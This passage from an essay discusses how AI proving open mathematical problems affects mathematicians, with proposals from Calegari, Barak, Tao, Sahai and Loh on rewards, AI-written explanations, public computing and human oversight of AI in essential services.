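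Rewards could also keep people in a subject after its biggest problem has been solved. Calegari's example is the classification of finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein set out a plan for it in 1972 and announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, though other mathematicians needed another two decades to fill one large gap. Many mathematicians then turned to other subjects, although interesting questions remained, such as why the Monster exists. The Monster is the largest of the 26 finite simple groups outside the regular families.

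People proved that theorem, mostly without computers, and the subject still lost much of its appeal. Slower AI would not have prevented this. Calegari wants departments to hire mathematicians who return to such subjects and explore what the first proof missed, as Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon did when they began a simpler version of the classification.

This advice may be harder to follow when a whole area changes overnight. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who studies probability, found that the October release included claimed solutions to every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Calegari sees much less damage in his own field, where the release barely touched the main problems of the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures linking number theory with other parts of mathematics. He argues that famous problems only mark the edge of what people understand,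 so solving them opens new areas to study. I find this convincing for mathematics as a whole, but it is less comforting for someone with five years of funding to work on a problem that has since been solved.

Changing rewards takes outsiders very little effort and needs no company's permission, so Calegari thinks mathematicians should work on that instead of trying to change how trillion-dollar companies behave. New rewards could restore much of the lost understanding, but not the chance to be first. Large funders and learned societies could make the change less risky for any one department by changing their grants and prizes at the same time.

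### Using AI to explain

Companies could also give their models different work. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked for OpenAI, argues on the blog Windows on Theory that solving open problems was a quick way to convince sceptics that AI could do research mathematics. Now that they have been convinced, Barak sees no reason for problem-solving to remain AI's main use in the field. Models could write explanations, pose questions and build theories. Euclid and al-Khwarizmi became famous largely for organising what other people had found.

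Barak expects AI to help people keep up by finding better abstractions, meaning ideas that let someone use a large body of knowledge without following every detail. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics because earlier physicists and mathematicians found such abstractions. But that took decades, and they knew what other humans found confusing. OpenAI's October papers suggest that models that are excellent at finding proofs can still explain them badly, at least when nobody has trained or asked them to explain them well.

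Tao wants AI to take on this supporting role too. In the Caltech lecture *Math 2.0*, Tao contrasts the present emphasis on solving problems automatically with a future in which AI helps sustain the mathematical community and its understanding. A company could put some of its computing power into this without making its models less capable. But it would have to believe that a clear explanation is as good an advertisement as a famous theorem, and the events of September suggest otherwise.

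Public computing would let universities decide how to use the models. In the report that Tao described in October, the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences gives priority to independent verification, access to AI, and education. Public access would help students at poor universities, and independent checkers would not have to rely on the companies whose results they were checking. Governments would have to pay for it. Because it would also give more people powerful tools, famous problems would probably be solved even faster, so public computing is unlikely to help preserve first discoveries.

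### More mathematicians

If machines produce ideas faster than people can absorb them, one remedy is to train more people. Sahai imagines many research groups, each spending a term or a year studying one set of AI's ideas with AI's help. Together they would form a "deployable intellectual reserve" that society could call on when an important discovery needed explaining.

Sahai's example is a fusion power plant that AI has designed using principles nobody has thought of. It would produce a terawatt, about a thousand times as much as a large nuclear reactor. AI might prove mathematically that the design is safe, but a proof applies only to a model of the plant. Someone has to ask whether the model matches the real materials, what happens to the stored energy when the plant shuts down, and what the designers forgot to consider. Sahai acknowledges that people don't always improve a technical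 decision and that AI might one day answer these questions better. But then people would have to accept enormous risks for reasons that none of them understood.

The example gives taxpayers a better reason to fund understanding than a theorem's beauty does. It supports training engineers and applied mathematicians more than it supports paying people to study every one of OpenAI's October results, though a society can't always know in advance which theory it will need. Barak recalls that in 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy thought number theory had no use in war, but it later became the basis of modern codes.

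Loh applies the same idea to every profession. Banks, water companies and other essential services would each need an expert in charge of what AI does there. Loh argues that mathematicians will earn a place in this future only if they publicly commit to helping humanity flourish and are willing to change their work to do so, because outsiders have little reason to protect a profession that seems to serve itself. This argument supports paying for teaching and oversight, but it is hard to reconcile with reserving famous theorems for professors.

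Because there would be too few experts, Loh thinks AI companies would have to slow down until enough people could oversee their systems, or disasters would force them to. This is too optimistic about the effect of disasters. A company gets the profits from its system while its customers or neighbours suffer most of the damage, so it might deploy one with nobody competent in charge and keep doing so after several accidents. The liability rule in the SAFE AI draft would make the developer pay for more of that damage, giving it a reason to wait for the experts.
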